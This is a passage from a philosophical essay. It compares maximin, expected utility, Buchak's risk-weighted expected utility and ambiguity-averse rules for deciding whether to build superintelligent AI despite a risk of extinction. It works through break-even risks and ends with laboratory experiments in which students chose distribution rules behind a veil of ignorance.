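Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic is meant to exclude far-fetched fears, but it is in tension with the requirement that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Someone who calls extinction by AI realistic and extinction by alien invasion far-fetched has already judged the first to be more likely. If she is sure that the risk from AI is at least one in 10,000, she isn't completely ignorant of the odds.

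Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, sensibly suggests that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so by this standard extinction deserves attention even on the lowest of the estimates above. But Price's rule depends on both the size of a harm and its probability, as expected utility does, so it is a good reason to take the danger seriously but not to disregard the benefits.

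### Gains that people would miss

If AI offered only more money, people in rich countries might be able to do without it. That claim is easier to defend on Jonathan Aldred's interpretation of Gardiner's condition, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his reading, people can care about the gains as long as they regard some outcomes as so bad that gains of that kind could never outweigh them. A man might be delighted to have a bigger house and still think that no number of bigger houses could justify a risk of human extinction.

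That defence is much less convincing when the gain is a cure. Suppose a woman of 35 has a disease that will kill her within three years. AI might give her decades of life, which is what extinction would take from a healthy woman her age. Life may be too important to risk for income, but it doesn't follow that it is too important to risk for more life. Behind the veil, a party doesn't know whether she has the disease, so she can't treat a cure as a luxury.

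How much people would miss these gains depends on what medicine can achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that weaker AI systems would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. But he also imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since the wait would expose them to less risk of death than ten years does now. People in that world could come much closer to doing without superintelligence, but a seriously ill person today has no such prospect.

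The philosopher Greg Bognar argued in 2011 that Gardiner's principle is redundant because, where its conditions hold, treating the possible outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected utility gives the same answer. Jones's figures illustrate Bognar's point. Under Jones's more cautious utility function, life today is worth 6, life with unlimited wealth is worth 7 and death is worth 0. An even chance of wealth or death is worth 3.5, which is less than 6, so this method, like maximin, favours forgoing an AI that only makes people rich. In the build-or-forgo table, where AI brings much larger gains, an even chance of success is worth 9.5 and forgoing is worth 9.2. Equal probabilities therefore narrowly favour building, while maximin applied to the worst outcome still favours forgoing. But the large gains also mean that Gardiner's conditions don't hold, so Gardiner wouldn't recommend maximin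 here.

Bognar's method also has a weakness, because its probabilities depend on how we list the outcomes. If we split success into an AI that cures ageing and an AI that is merely useful, the probability the method assigns to extinction falls from a half to a third, even though we have no new evidence about AI.

### Is an ordinary lifespan good enough?

Guaranteeing a minimum, as maximin does, is worth a large sacrifice only if people can accept that minimum. Bostrom thinks the minimum without superintelligence is very bad. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody does. Without the technology, everyone now alive will still die, most within a few decades, and many of the poorest will never have had a comfortable year.

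A defender of forgoing AI can reply that people can accept an ordinary death but not a sudden universal one. They know roughly how long they will live, and they plan around it when they have children, save for retirement and write their wills. A woman who dies at 82 may have seen her grandchildren grow up, whereas extinction would kill them too. Rawls's argument about the strains of commitment supports this reply, since billions of people already live with ordinary mortality, and the parties could honestly promise to go on doing so.

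But not everyone lives to 82. A father dying at 40 might find it very hard to uphold an agreement that stopped the research that could have saved him. Even a death in old age might be harder to accept if people believed that a government had prevented a cure.

Catriona McKinnon uses Rawls's ideas to argue for precautions against climate change, but her argument is harder to apply to AI. She compares the mistake of spending a great deal to prevent a catastrophe that would never have happened with the mistake of letting a catastrophe make human survival very difficult. The first wastes money that could have served better purposes, while the second leaves future generations in conditions that nobody could agree to. If society mistakenly forgoes an AI that would have been safe, it loses more than money, because people die whom the AI would have cured. Those deaths are the same kind of loss as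 extinction, though a smaller one.

Poverty is a weaker reason than ageing to take the gamble, because society has other ways to reduce it. The difference principle would already require the society in the table to do more for its worse-off tenth, for example through taxes and public services, before it considered risking everyone's life. Ageing has no comparable remedy, because young people can't transfer years of life to old people.

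Whether the minimum is acceptable therefore depends mostly on a person's health and age. It is probably acceptable to a healthy young person in a reasonably fair society, but may not be acceptable to someone who will soon die without a cure.

### Who counts as worse off?

Bostrom argues that concern for the badly off should favor launching superintelligence earlier. Prioritarian views hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off, and the poor, the old and the sick generally gain most from an early launch.

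In the build-or-forgo table, counting each worse-off person's utility ten times as heavily as a better-off person's raises the break-even risk from 52% to about 61%. If only the worse-off count, it is 80%, which is also the result of applying maximin to the expected utilities of the two positions.

Bostrom thinks that the younger populations of poor countries aren't enough to reverse the argument there. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Because people in poor countries are younger on average, the gap in average remaining years of life is much smaller, but they still have fewer years left.

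The argument is less secure if lifespan helps determine who is badly off. Bostrom considers the view that people are better off if they have already lived longer. On this view, the young, who generally benefit from a later launch, would have a stronger claim. He rejects it with an example in which two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30 unless treated, and the only dose would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less time.

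Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which makes the two claims equal. In rich countries this would usually strengthen the case for an early launch, because today's children would count as better off than today's older adults. The children can expect to live longer because they will benefit from decades of medical progress.

The clearest exception is the view that about 70 years make a full life, though Bostrom rejects it. On this view, a 75-year-old has little to gain or lose from superintelligence, while a 20-year-old could lose 50 valuable years. Giving priority to the worse off would then favour the young, and therefore a later launch.

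Bostrom gives priority to people who are badly off before the launch, but if the launch kills everyone, a healthy child who dies at six has also fared very badly. A prioritarian could instead give extra weight to lives that turn out badly in the end. If we take the square root of each person's final utility before averaging, for example, the break-even risk in the table falls from 52% to about 31%. Priority for the worse off can therefore favour either haste or caution, depending on whether we judge people's positions before or after the gamble.

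### When both choices could end in extinction

Maximin can rule out AI only if the worst outcome of forgoing it is better than extinction. Bostrom disputes that it is, because a world without superintelligence could still have terrible wars and pandemics, and he expects dangers from other technologies to grow. If an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, the worst outcome has a utility of 0 whether or not society develops AI, so maximin ranks the two options equally.

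Breaking the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes would favour building AI at any risk short of certainty, as in the earlier asteroid example. Gardiner could exclude a one-in-a-billion asteroid as unrealistic. He would find it harder to exclude pandemics and nuclear war, although either might well leave some survivors.

A cautious person would presumably want to know which choice makes extinction less likely. Suppose that pandemics and war have a 5% chance of killing everyone this century and that a successful AI would remove both dangers. Building it is then safer if the AI itself has a 4% chance of killing everyone, but not if that chance is 10%. The calculation also has to include new dangers. Bostrom acknowledges that systems slightly short of superintelligence could help more people make biological weapons. Comparing the two choices requires some idea of the probabilities, which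 maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

The possibility of a fate worse than death can break the tie. If a hostile AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions, with a utility of −19, the worst outcome of building AI is worse than extinction by a pandemic, so maximin again favours forgoing it. But forgoing AI might also lead to something worse than death. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control that moves the world towards totalitarianism. If that could become as bad as the worst thing an AI might do, maximin again gives no answer.

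If some fates are worse than death, maximin can also require a society to build AI that is certain to cause extinction. Suppose that one person in a society without AI is in such constant pain that her life has a utility of −1. The worst outcome of forgoing AI is then −1, while the worst outcome of building it is 0, because a failed project would kill everyone, including her. Rawls avoids the conclusion that society must build the AI because he compares the primary goods of social groups, not how individuals feel about being alive. But anyone who applies maximin directly to individual utilities has to accept that conclusion or restrict the rule.

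### When would Sunstein use maximin?

Sunstein lists four situations in which maximin could be attractive to a regulator. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating the worst case anyway, either because it is very bad and fairly likely or because it is so bad that even a tiny chance matters. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. In the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities. He is more hesitant about maximin when eliminating a danger would also eliminate very large gains. New technologies sometimes offer a small or unknown chance of what he calls "miracles", which he sees as a possible mirror image of worst cases.

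In later work that discusses AI directly, Sunstein worries that maximin becomes trivial if it applies only when people care little about the gains, since nobody needs a principle to tell them to avoid a catastrophe when they would lose nothing by doing so. He therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often give rough answers to these questions without knowing any probabilities.

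Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better. That is reasonable if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is a minor inconvenience and the difference between 10 and 15 is large.

Sunstein also points out that a society may face many possible catastrophes at once. If it spends whatever is necessary to eliminate one of them, it may have no money left to deal with a lesser hazard that has a 90% chance of doing serious harm.

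The AI gamble meets only some of Sunstein's conditions. Extinction is much worse than anything likely to result from forgoing AI, unless forgoing it could also lead to extinction. But Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when the options offer similar gains and following the rule doesn't cause extremely large losses. Forgoing a technology that could cure most diseases may well cause such losses.

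He nevertheless thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that some of these measures will turn out to be excessive. Such measures needn't include a permanent ban. A year of safety testing is easier to justify by the same reasoning because it would sacrifice much less of the technology's benefits than a ban would.

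### Can a cautious rule allow trade-offs?

A simpler alternative to maximin is to choose whichever option is less likely to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precautionary rules of this kind are incoherent. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, restates and extends his results, and gives slowing down AI research as an example of the decisions they concern.

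The first rule that Peterson considered ranks one option above another if it is less likely to be fatal, and ranks them equally if they are equally likely to be fatal. Imagine two AI systems that each carry a 1% risk of extinction. One has a 90% chance of curing cancer and the other has a 50% chance. The first is better, but the rule ranks them equally. A supporter of precaution can easily fix this by using the benefits to break ties.

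Peterson's second result is harder to avoid. It concerns a weaker rule that rejects an option only if its risk of catastrophe is sufficiently higher than the alternative's and neither risk is negligible. He showed that this rule conflicts with a set of conditions, one of which allows ordinary benefits to make up for some increase in the risk of catastrophe. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), by Thomas Boyer-Kassem, objects that Peterson assumes catastrophes and ordinary benefits are comparable, which supporters of precaution deny.

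Stewart shows that the conflict remains without that assumption, even when people can't compare all the probabilities. It arises if there is even one case in which a person may choose an option whose risk is sufficiently higher. In this form the result is almost a truism, since a rule that forbids all such choices can't permit one of them. But it shows how much society could lose by following the rule. If two percentage points count as a sufficient difference, society must reject an AI that cures every disease in favour of a much less useful one that is two points safer.

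Stefánsson examines two ways of making precautionary rules less absolute. One is to ignore small differences in risk. Suppose society ignores any difference of less than one percentage point. It would replace an AI that has a 1% risk of causing extinction with a more useful one at 1.9%, then replace that with a still more useful one at 2.8%, and so on. After ten replacements the risk is 10%. But the rule favours the first system over the last, because their risks differ by nine percentage points, so society's preferences form a cycle.

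The other way is to ignore any risk below a threshold, such as 1%. Two independent AI projects that each carry a 0.6% risk would then be acceptable separately but not together, because their combined risk is about 1.2%. A regulator therefore couldn't assess projects one at a time. Stefánsson says it would have to evaluate every policy it will ever consider at once, which isn't feasible. His results don't cover complete ignorance, in which people can't say which of two options is riskier, but he thinks we are almost never in that situation.

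*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* also describes a way to combine trade-offs with caution. A chooser considers every probability estimate she finds credible and keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility on at least one of them. From these, she chooses the option that does best on its most pessimistic credible estimate.

In the build-or-forgo table, suppose the credible estimates of extinction risk run from one in a million to 37%. The expected utility of building is then at least 12, compared with 9.2 for forgoing, so the first step rules out forgoing. If the estimates run up to 95%, the first step rules out neither option. The expected utility of building could then be as low as 0.95, well below that of forgoing, so the chooser forgoes AI. Her decision depends on whether she finds pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares credible.

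## Is there a defensible rule between maximin and expected utility?

Expected utility would let society run a 52% risk of extinction in the build-or-forgo table, while maximin, applied to the worst outcome, would allow no risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility includes both rules as special cases and allows many degrees of caution between them.

### Counting up from the worst outcome

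Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains the rule with the example of a man who could leave a dull but stable job for a start-up. The dull job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing, which would leave him scraping by with a utility of 1. It also has a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the dull job's, so someone who maximises expected utility would take the new job.

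We can get the same figure by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. The man is sure of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more than that, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

Buchak's rule replaces each probability *q* in this sum with *r*(*q*), where the function *r* describes how much weight a person gives to improvements that he has only a chance of getting. If an option's possible utilities, from worst to best, are *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on, and *q*₂ is the probability of getting at least *u*₂, then:

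Risk-weighted expected utility = *u*₁ + *r*(*q*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*q*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

The function *r* must give no weight to an impossible improvement and full weight to a certain one, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If *r*(*q*) = *q*, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*q*) = *q*², the 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and the 30% chance a weight of 0.09. The start-up is then worth about 3.1, and the man should keep his dull job.

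Expected utility allows for some caution, but some common choices don't fit it whatever the utilities are. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses the best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais. People typically prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies the reverse. Buchak's rule allows both choices, for instance if *r*(*q*) = *q*² and utility is the square root of the amount won.

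Harsanyi would have called that a mistake by the people choosing. Buchak answers that knowing how good and how likely the outcomes are doesn't settle how to combine them, and that taking the average is only one way. Her answer is more convincing for gambles that can't be repeated. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin toss for $10 with a certain $4. Someone who can make this choice hundreds of times should take the coin tosses unless she is extraordinarily cautious, because she is almost certain to average about $5 per toss. Someone who can make it only once has no such assurance. A society can't repeat a gamble with extinction if it loses, so averages are a less obvious guide there than for an insurance company.

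### The break-even risk

In the build-or-forgo table, a party who forgoes AI is sure of at least 2 and has a 90% chance of getting 8 more. If she builds it, she is sure of nothing. She has a probability of 1 − *p* of getting at least 10, and a probability of 0.9(1 − *p*) of getting another 10. So the two options are worth:

Forgo: 2 + 8*r*(0.9)

Build: 10*r*(1 − *p*) + 10*r*(0.9(1 − *p*))

If *r*(*q*) = *q*ᵏ, a higher *k* means more caution. For *k* = 2, forgoing is worth 2 + 8 × 0.81, or 8.48, and building is worth 18.1(1 − *p*)². The two are equal when *p* is about 32%.

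| *k* | Weight on the better half of outcomes | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 50% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 39% |
| 2 | 25% | 32% |
| 2.5 | 18% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | almost none | 1.6% |

As *k* grows, the break-even risk falls slowly toward zero, its value under maximin. When *k* is 10, the party gives the worse half of the outcomes about a thousand times as much weight as the better half, yet she still accepts a risk of nearly 10%.

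Harsanyi's utilities already include people's caution about risk, so they can't be used in this calculation, because Buchak's formula would count that caution again. On Buchak's reading of the table, success can be twice as good for a better-off person as her present life, and she can still refuse a coin toss between success and death. If *k* is 2, she would accept at most a 29% risk of death for herself. Anyone who applies the rule to AI therefore has to say how much better it would make life, and can't base that judgment on what people would risk for it.

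### How cautious should a party be?

Buchak thinks people can reasonably have very different attitudes to risk in their own lives, but that some attitudes are unreasonable. A woman who never drives because she might have an accident may be consistent, but Buchak would still call her unreasonable because she gives too little weight to what she misses.

Buchak proposes a different rule for choosing on someone else's behalf, which she calls the Risk Principle. If we know the person's attitude to risk, we should use it. Otherwise we should assume the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could have, so that nobody can complain that we took a risk that was too great for them. Suppose you are treating an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and you can't tell which. Heat would cure a spasm completely but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave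 moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. If you don't know how your acquaintance feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

The veil hides the parties' attitudes to risk, so Buchak gives them this most cautious reasonable attitude. Like Harsanyi, she gives them equal chances of being each person. She calls the resulting view relative prioritarianism. On this view, benefits count for more if they go to people who are worse off than others in their society. With *k* = 2 and a society of two people, the worse-off person counts three times as much as the better-off one, so taking 1 from the worse-off person is justified only if the other gains at least 3. A utilitarian would accept the transfer for a gain of 1, and a follower of maximin would never accept it.

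It is hard to say how cautious a reasonable person can be. In her paper on climate change, Buchak speculatively suggests that giving the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half is close to the limit. This corresponds to a *k* of about 2.5 and a break-even risk of about 27% in the AI table. Values of *k* of 10 or more are far outside the limit, and she says explicitly that maximin is unreasonable. So her approach roughly halves the break-even risk under expected utility, but lowering it to 1% would also require changing the utilities.

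It is also unclear why caution should be the default. Buchak imagines a driver who finds that her car's back seat belts are broken. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them without seat belts, but not to make them late by fixing the belts. Buchak admits she doesn't know why this asymmetry exists, and relies on the fact that it fits our ordinary practice. But in her example, caution delays the passengers only a little. If forgoing AI shortens a sick woman's life by 30 years, she could reasonably complain that nobody should have assumed she preferred caution.

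Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, accepts part of the principle. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous section, where they would all be badly injured if their leader fell. The leader can't consult the others, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back, although they agree on the odds and how much the summit matters. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which requires giving the cautious minority more weight than its numbers alone would give it.

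But Pettigrew thinks Buchak goes too far in letting the most cautious attitude an unknown person might have decide which risks we may take for him. Her principle would forbid taking a risk for someone even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that he would object. Pettigrew would give cautious people extra weight, but not a veto. He points out that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens think them too dangerous. His view seems right, and it would raise the acceptable risk in the AI table to more than 27%, by an amount that depends on how cautious people actually are.

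### Overruling everyone at once

A party who uses Buchak's rule can choose an option even though every person she might turn out to be would reject it. Nebel shows this with two people, Cat and Dan, and an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Everyone in his example, including the party, has the same attitude to risk, *r*(*q*) = *q*².

| Option | Heads | Tails | Worth to Cat | Worth to Dan | Worth to the party |
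|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat 24, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 32 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| B | Cat 52, Dan 24 | Cat 24, Dan 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| C | Cat 32, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 24 | 38 | 26 | 30 |

Cat and Dan each prefer A to B. But a party who doesn't know which of them she is faces four equally likely outcomes under each option: 24, 32, 32 and 56 for A, and 24, 24, 52 and 52 for B. B is better by Buchak's formula, so the party chooses it, even though she knows she would prefer A whether she were Cat or Dan.

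The party's choice of B over C is just as awkward. If we rank-weight Cat's and Dan's utilities as Buchak recommends, C gives a distribution worth 32 however the coin lands, and B gives one worth 31. Nebel argues that this choice undermines Buchak's case, since she wants the veil to produce choices that we can justify to each person.

He also considers two ways of avoiding the party's single combined lottery. One is to value each distribution first and then adjust for risk, but this can still go against a preference that everyone shares. The other is to value each person's prospects for that person and then give priority to whoever has the worse prospects. This is consistent with unanimous preferences, but it can favor an option that produces a worse distribution whatever happens.

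None of this changes the figures for AI. With *r*(*q*) = *q*ᵏ, all three methods give the same break-even risk in the build-or-forgo table, because failure leaves everyone at 0. The party also doesn't overrule everybody. When *k* is 2, her limit of 32% lies between the 29% that a better-off person would accept and the 55% that a worse-off person would accept. But if the parties are choosing a standing rule, it would also apply to gambles in which some people win and others lose, and Nebel's objection is serious for those gambles.

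Weithman objects instead to Buchak's assumption of equal chances, because he doubts that the parties could know the size of each social class. Class sizes affect the break-even risk, which for *k* = 2 would rise from 32% to 43% if half the people in the AI table were badly off instead of a tenth.

Buchak replies in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) by supposing we discovered a law of human behaviour that a certain kind of society always ends up with 60% of its people in the upper class and 20% in each of two others. The veil is meant to hide facts that would tempt people to favour themselves. This law isn't such a fact, because a party who knows that the upper class is large still doesn't know whether she belongs to it. Buchak concludes that the parties should have the information. If it is irrelevant to justice, their decision rule should ignore it.

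Weithman agrees that knowing the class sizes wouldn't make anyone biased, but he thinks the veil should also let people criticise their society's arrangements. The sizes depend on a society's technology, culture and labour markets, some of which may be unjust. If the parties base their principles on those arrangements, people can't then use the principles to criticise them. This is a good reason to exclude class sizes when choosing basic principles of justice. Weithman limits his objection to that choice, however, and allows that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to share the costs of climate policies with uncertain benefits. A decision about AI development looks more like one of these narrower questions.

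### When the odds are unknown

Buchak's rule needs a value for *p*. People who think nobody has one can still be cautious by using a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. They work out each option's expected utility under every probability they find credible, then choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

A party who knows the class sizes in the AI table but not the risk treats the highest credible risk as the true one. She builds the AI if that risk is below 52%.

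Ignorance about her own position has the opposite effect, making her more willing to risk extinction. If she knows only that between 5% and 30% of people are badly off, her expected utility is lowest when she assumes 30%. The badly off have the most to gain relative to what they have now, so the break-even risk rises to 55%. If she had no idea how many people were badly off, she would have to consider the possibility that everyone was, and the break-even risk would rise to 80%, the same as on the worst-position reading of maximin. If she also had no idea of the extinction risk, building AI might be worth nothing, and she would forgo it, as the most cautious form of maximin requires.

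This rule reflects ambiguity aversion, a common preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, illustrates it with two coins. You know the first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. Most people would rather bet $10 on heads with the first coin, even though they would put the chance of heads at one half for both. Similarly, someone might prefer an AI system with a well-established 10% risk of disaster to one whose risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%.

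Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is a kind of risk aversion. With the first coin, the chance of winning is certainly 50%, while with the second it is either 0 or 100%. People who dislike the second bet are avoiding a wider spread of possible chances, much as they might avoid a wider spread of possible winnings. So if Buchak is right that parties should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be, they should also be averse to ambiguity, which her formula doesn't allow for.

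He then works out what such parties would choose, using a theory he developed with Richard Bradley. In this theory people can value chances themselves, so raising the chance of a good life from 0 to 10% may be worth more to them than raising it from 40% to 50%. Behind the veil, the theory leads to a form of egalitarianism in which a well-off person's life adds more to the value of a society if everyone else is equally well off. Utilitarians deny this, and so do prioritarians who judge each person's claim by her absolute level of well-being. Stefánsson concludes that the veil supports their views only if rational parties don't care about ambiguity.

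Whether the parties should care about ambiguity is disputed. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) doubts that avoiding ambiguity is a rational aim and thinks people should look for robust choices instead. Stefánsson himself mentions that one could take his result as a reason to distrust the veil, since a small change in how we describe the parties' beliefs leads to a different theory of justice.

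### Would knowing the odds make a party bolder?

In practice, disliking risk and disliking ambiguity often lead to the same decision. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that either can be a good reason to divide a donation between several charities. But the decisions can differ once people learn the probabilities. Suppose researchers established that the risk of extinction from AI was exactly 40%. A party who had been cautious only because of ambiguity would then maximise expected utility and build, since 40% is below her limit of 52%. A party with a *k* of 2.5 would still refuse, because her limit is 27%.

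In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for both the difference principle and precautionary principles. This is persuasive for the difference principle. People who think the worst-off have a special claim on society don't usually think so because they don't know how many people are badly off, and they would still think so if they learned the number.

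Her claim is less convincing for extinction. People worry about AI partly because experts disagree so widely, and good evidence that the risk was very low would reasonably reassure them. A party can also be cautious in both ways. If the credible estimates run up to 37%, a party who is averse only to ambiguity would build, because 37% is below her limit of 52%. A party who knows that the risk is 20% would build even with a *k* of 2.5. But a party with a *k* of 2.5 who also assumes the highest credible risk would forgo AI, because 37% is above her limit.

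### If the future might be terrible

In the cases so far, extinction has been the worst outcome, and greater caution has meant accepting less risk of it. Pettigrew shows that this can change if the future might contain enormous suffering. He imagines a donor choosing between a charity that makes human extinction less likely and one that works towards a peaceful end to humanity. There are four possible futures, each valued by its total human happiness, where one unit is a year of an extremely happy life.

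| Future | Probability without a donation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people live very happily for a billion years | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | about 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Humanity goes extinct within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Ten billion people live in misery for a billion years | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

Either charity would change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities would adjust in proportion. Preventing extinction makes both the happy future and the miserable one more likely. Since the happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one, donating to the first charity raises expected value by about a billion units.

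Suppose the donor uses Buchak's rule with a *k* of 1.5. The weight on the happy future shrinks from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one grows from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The misery now counts for almost five times as much as the happiness, so the donor should support the charity that hastens extinction.

A *k* of 1.5 isn't extreme. It is well within the limit Buchak suggested, and a birdwatcher with this attitude to risk would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species about as much as a guarantee of seeing 35. In the build-or-forgo table, where death is the worst outcome, the same attitude lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 52% to 39%. Whether risk avoidance protects humanity therefore depends on which other outcomes are possible. If building AI or forgoing it could lead to a future much worse than extinction, a cautious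 party may choose whichever option makes that future less likely, even at a higher risk of extinction.

Pettigrew finds that his result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction. It also holds if the happy future contains great art and science that are valuable apart from the pleasure they give, as long as they make that future less than about 2.5 times as good for a *k* of 1.5, or less than about eight times as good for a *k* of 1.6.

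The result is much more sensitive to the chance of the miserable future. If that chance were one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, a donor with a *k* of 1.5 should try to prevent extinction after all. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two figures, so the example is a poor guide to what anyone should do. But it does show that, under a moderately cautious rule, a tiny chance of a terrible future can be a reason to prefer extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with adding up happiness in this way, but doesn't say whether he agrees.

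### Respecting other people's caution

Pettigrew's argument has a stronger version. Most people dislike risk, so if we should choose for others according to their attitudes to risk, even a donor who doesn't mind it should support the second charity. Mogensen objects that Pettigrew applies people's attitudes to the wrong thing.

He gives an example with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the attitude *r*(*q*) = *q*². Each can have a well-being of 5 for certain, or a coin toss can give one of them 11 and the other 0. The toss makes total well-being 11 instead of 10 however it lands, so a rule that is cautious about the total chooses it. But the toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, so both would rather have the 5. If the point is to respect their caution, we should work out what each option is worth to each person before adding anything up. Pettigrew applies a group's attitude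 to total happiness, so Mogensen thinks Pettigrew can't defend his conclusion as a way of respecting anyone.

Mogensen's method also has a problem when a choice affects who will exist. If a person would not exist under some of an option's outcomes, the option has no risk-weighted value for them unless we assign a level of well-being to not existing. One could instead calculate an option's value to people given each possible population, and then weight the possible populations by Buchak's formula. In one of Mogensen's examples, a gamble is worth 6.67 under this approach, but adding a person whose life is worth living to one of its outcomes lowers the value to 4.55, even though everyone else's well-being stays the same. He knows of no method that avoids such results and still respects people's attitudes to risk.

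This limits an argument Buchak makes about climate change. She compares two policies. Free emissions carry a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost future people 10,000 units and a 95% chance of a gain of 500. A strict policy lowers the chance of disaster to 1% but brings no gain. Expected utility favours free emissions, at −25 compared with −100. With a *k* of 2.5, the strict policy is better, at about −250 compared with −760. Since we don't know how future people feel about risk, Buchak says we should assume they are as cautious as they reasonably could be. This makes sense if there will be future people under both policies, but if extinction is a possible outcome, there may be nobody whose caution we would be respecting.

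The problem doesn't arise for people alive today, who exist whichever way the AI gamble goes. But governments can ask most of them how much risk they would accept, and Buchak's own principle is to use people's risk attitudes where they are known. Her cautious default applies only to people who can't answer, such as small children.

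## What do people choose when they are put behind a veil?

Rawls and Harsanyi both reasoned about what people would choose behind a veil. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) asked university students instead, in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) reported on 98 such experiments in Canada, the United States and Poland in *Choosing Justice*.

### Five students and four rules

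In each experiment, five students read about four rules for judging how a society divides its income. The first rule maximizes the lowest income, which was the researchers' version of the difference principle. The second maximizes the average income, as Harsanyi would. The third does the same after guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, or floor. The fourth raises the average while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. Students who wanted a floor or a limit had to name a figure.

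In most of the experiments, the students first practised alone on problems like the one below. The class sizes come from *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which adapts the experiment for AI agents, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Income class | Share of households | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
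| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

Rawls's rule selects distribution 4 and Harsanyi's selects distribution 1. Maximizing the average with a floor of $13,000 selects distribution 3, because the floor rules out distribution 1 and distribution 3 has the highest average of those that remain. With a floor of $12,000 the choice would be distribution 1, the same as Harsanyi's, and with a floor of $15,000 it would be distribution 4, the same as Rawls's.

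After choosing a rule, each student drew a slip from a bag to find out which class they belonged to, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what the other rules would have paid. On one slip, a student in the lowest class would get $1.30 under Rawls's rule and 60 cents under Harsanyi's.

The group then had to agree on one rule for a larger payment, without knowing which distributions the researchers had prepared. They could talk as long as they liked and propose rules of their own, but the final secret vote had to be unanimous. If they couldn't agree, the researchers would pick a distribution at random.

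Of the 83 groups that needed a unanimous vote, 76 reached one. The other seven were all in Poland, where the experimenters mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes. Including groups that decided by majority, 81 groups chose a rule. About 78% of them chose the highest average with a floor, ten groups chose the highest average alone, and only one chose Rawls's rule.

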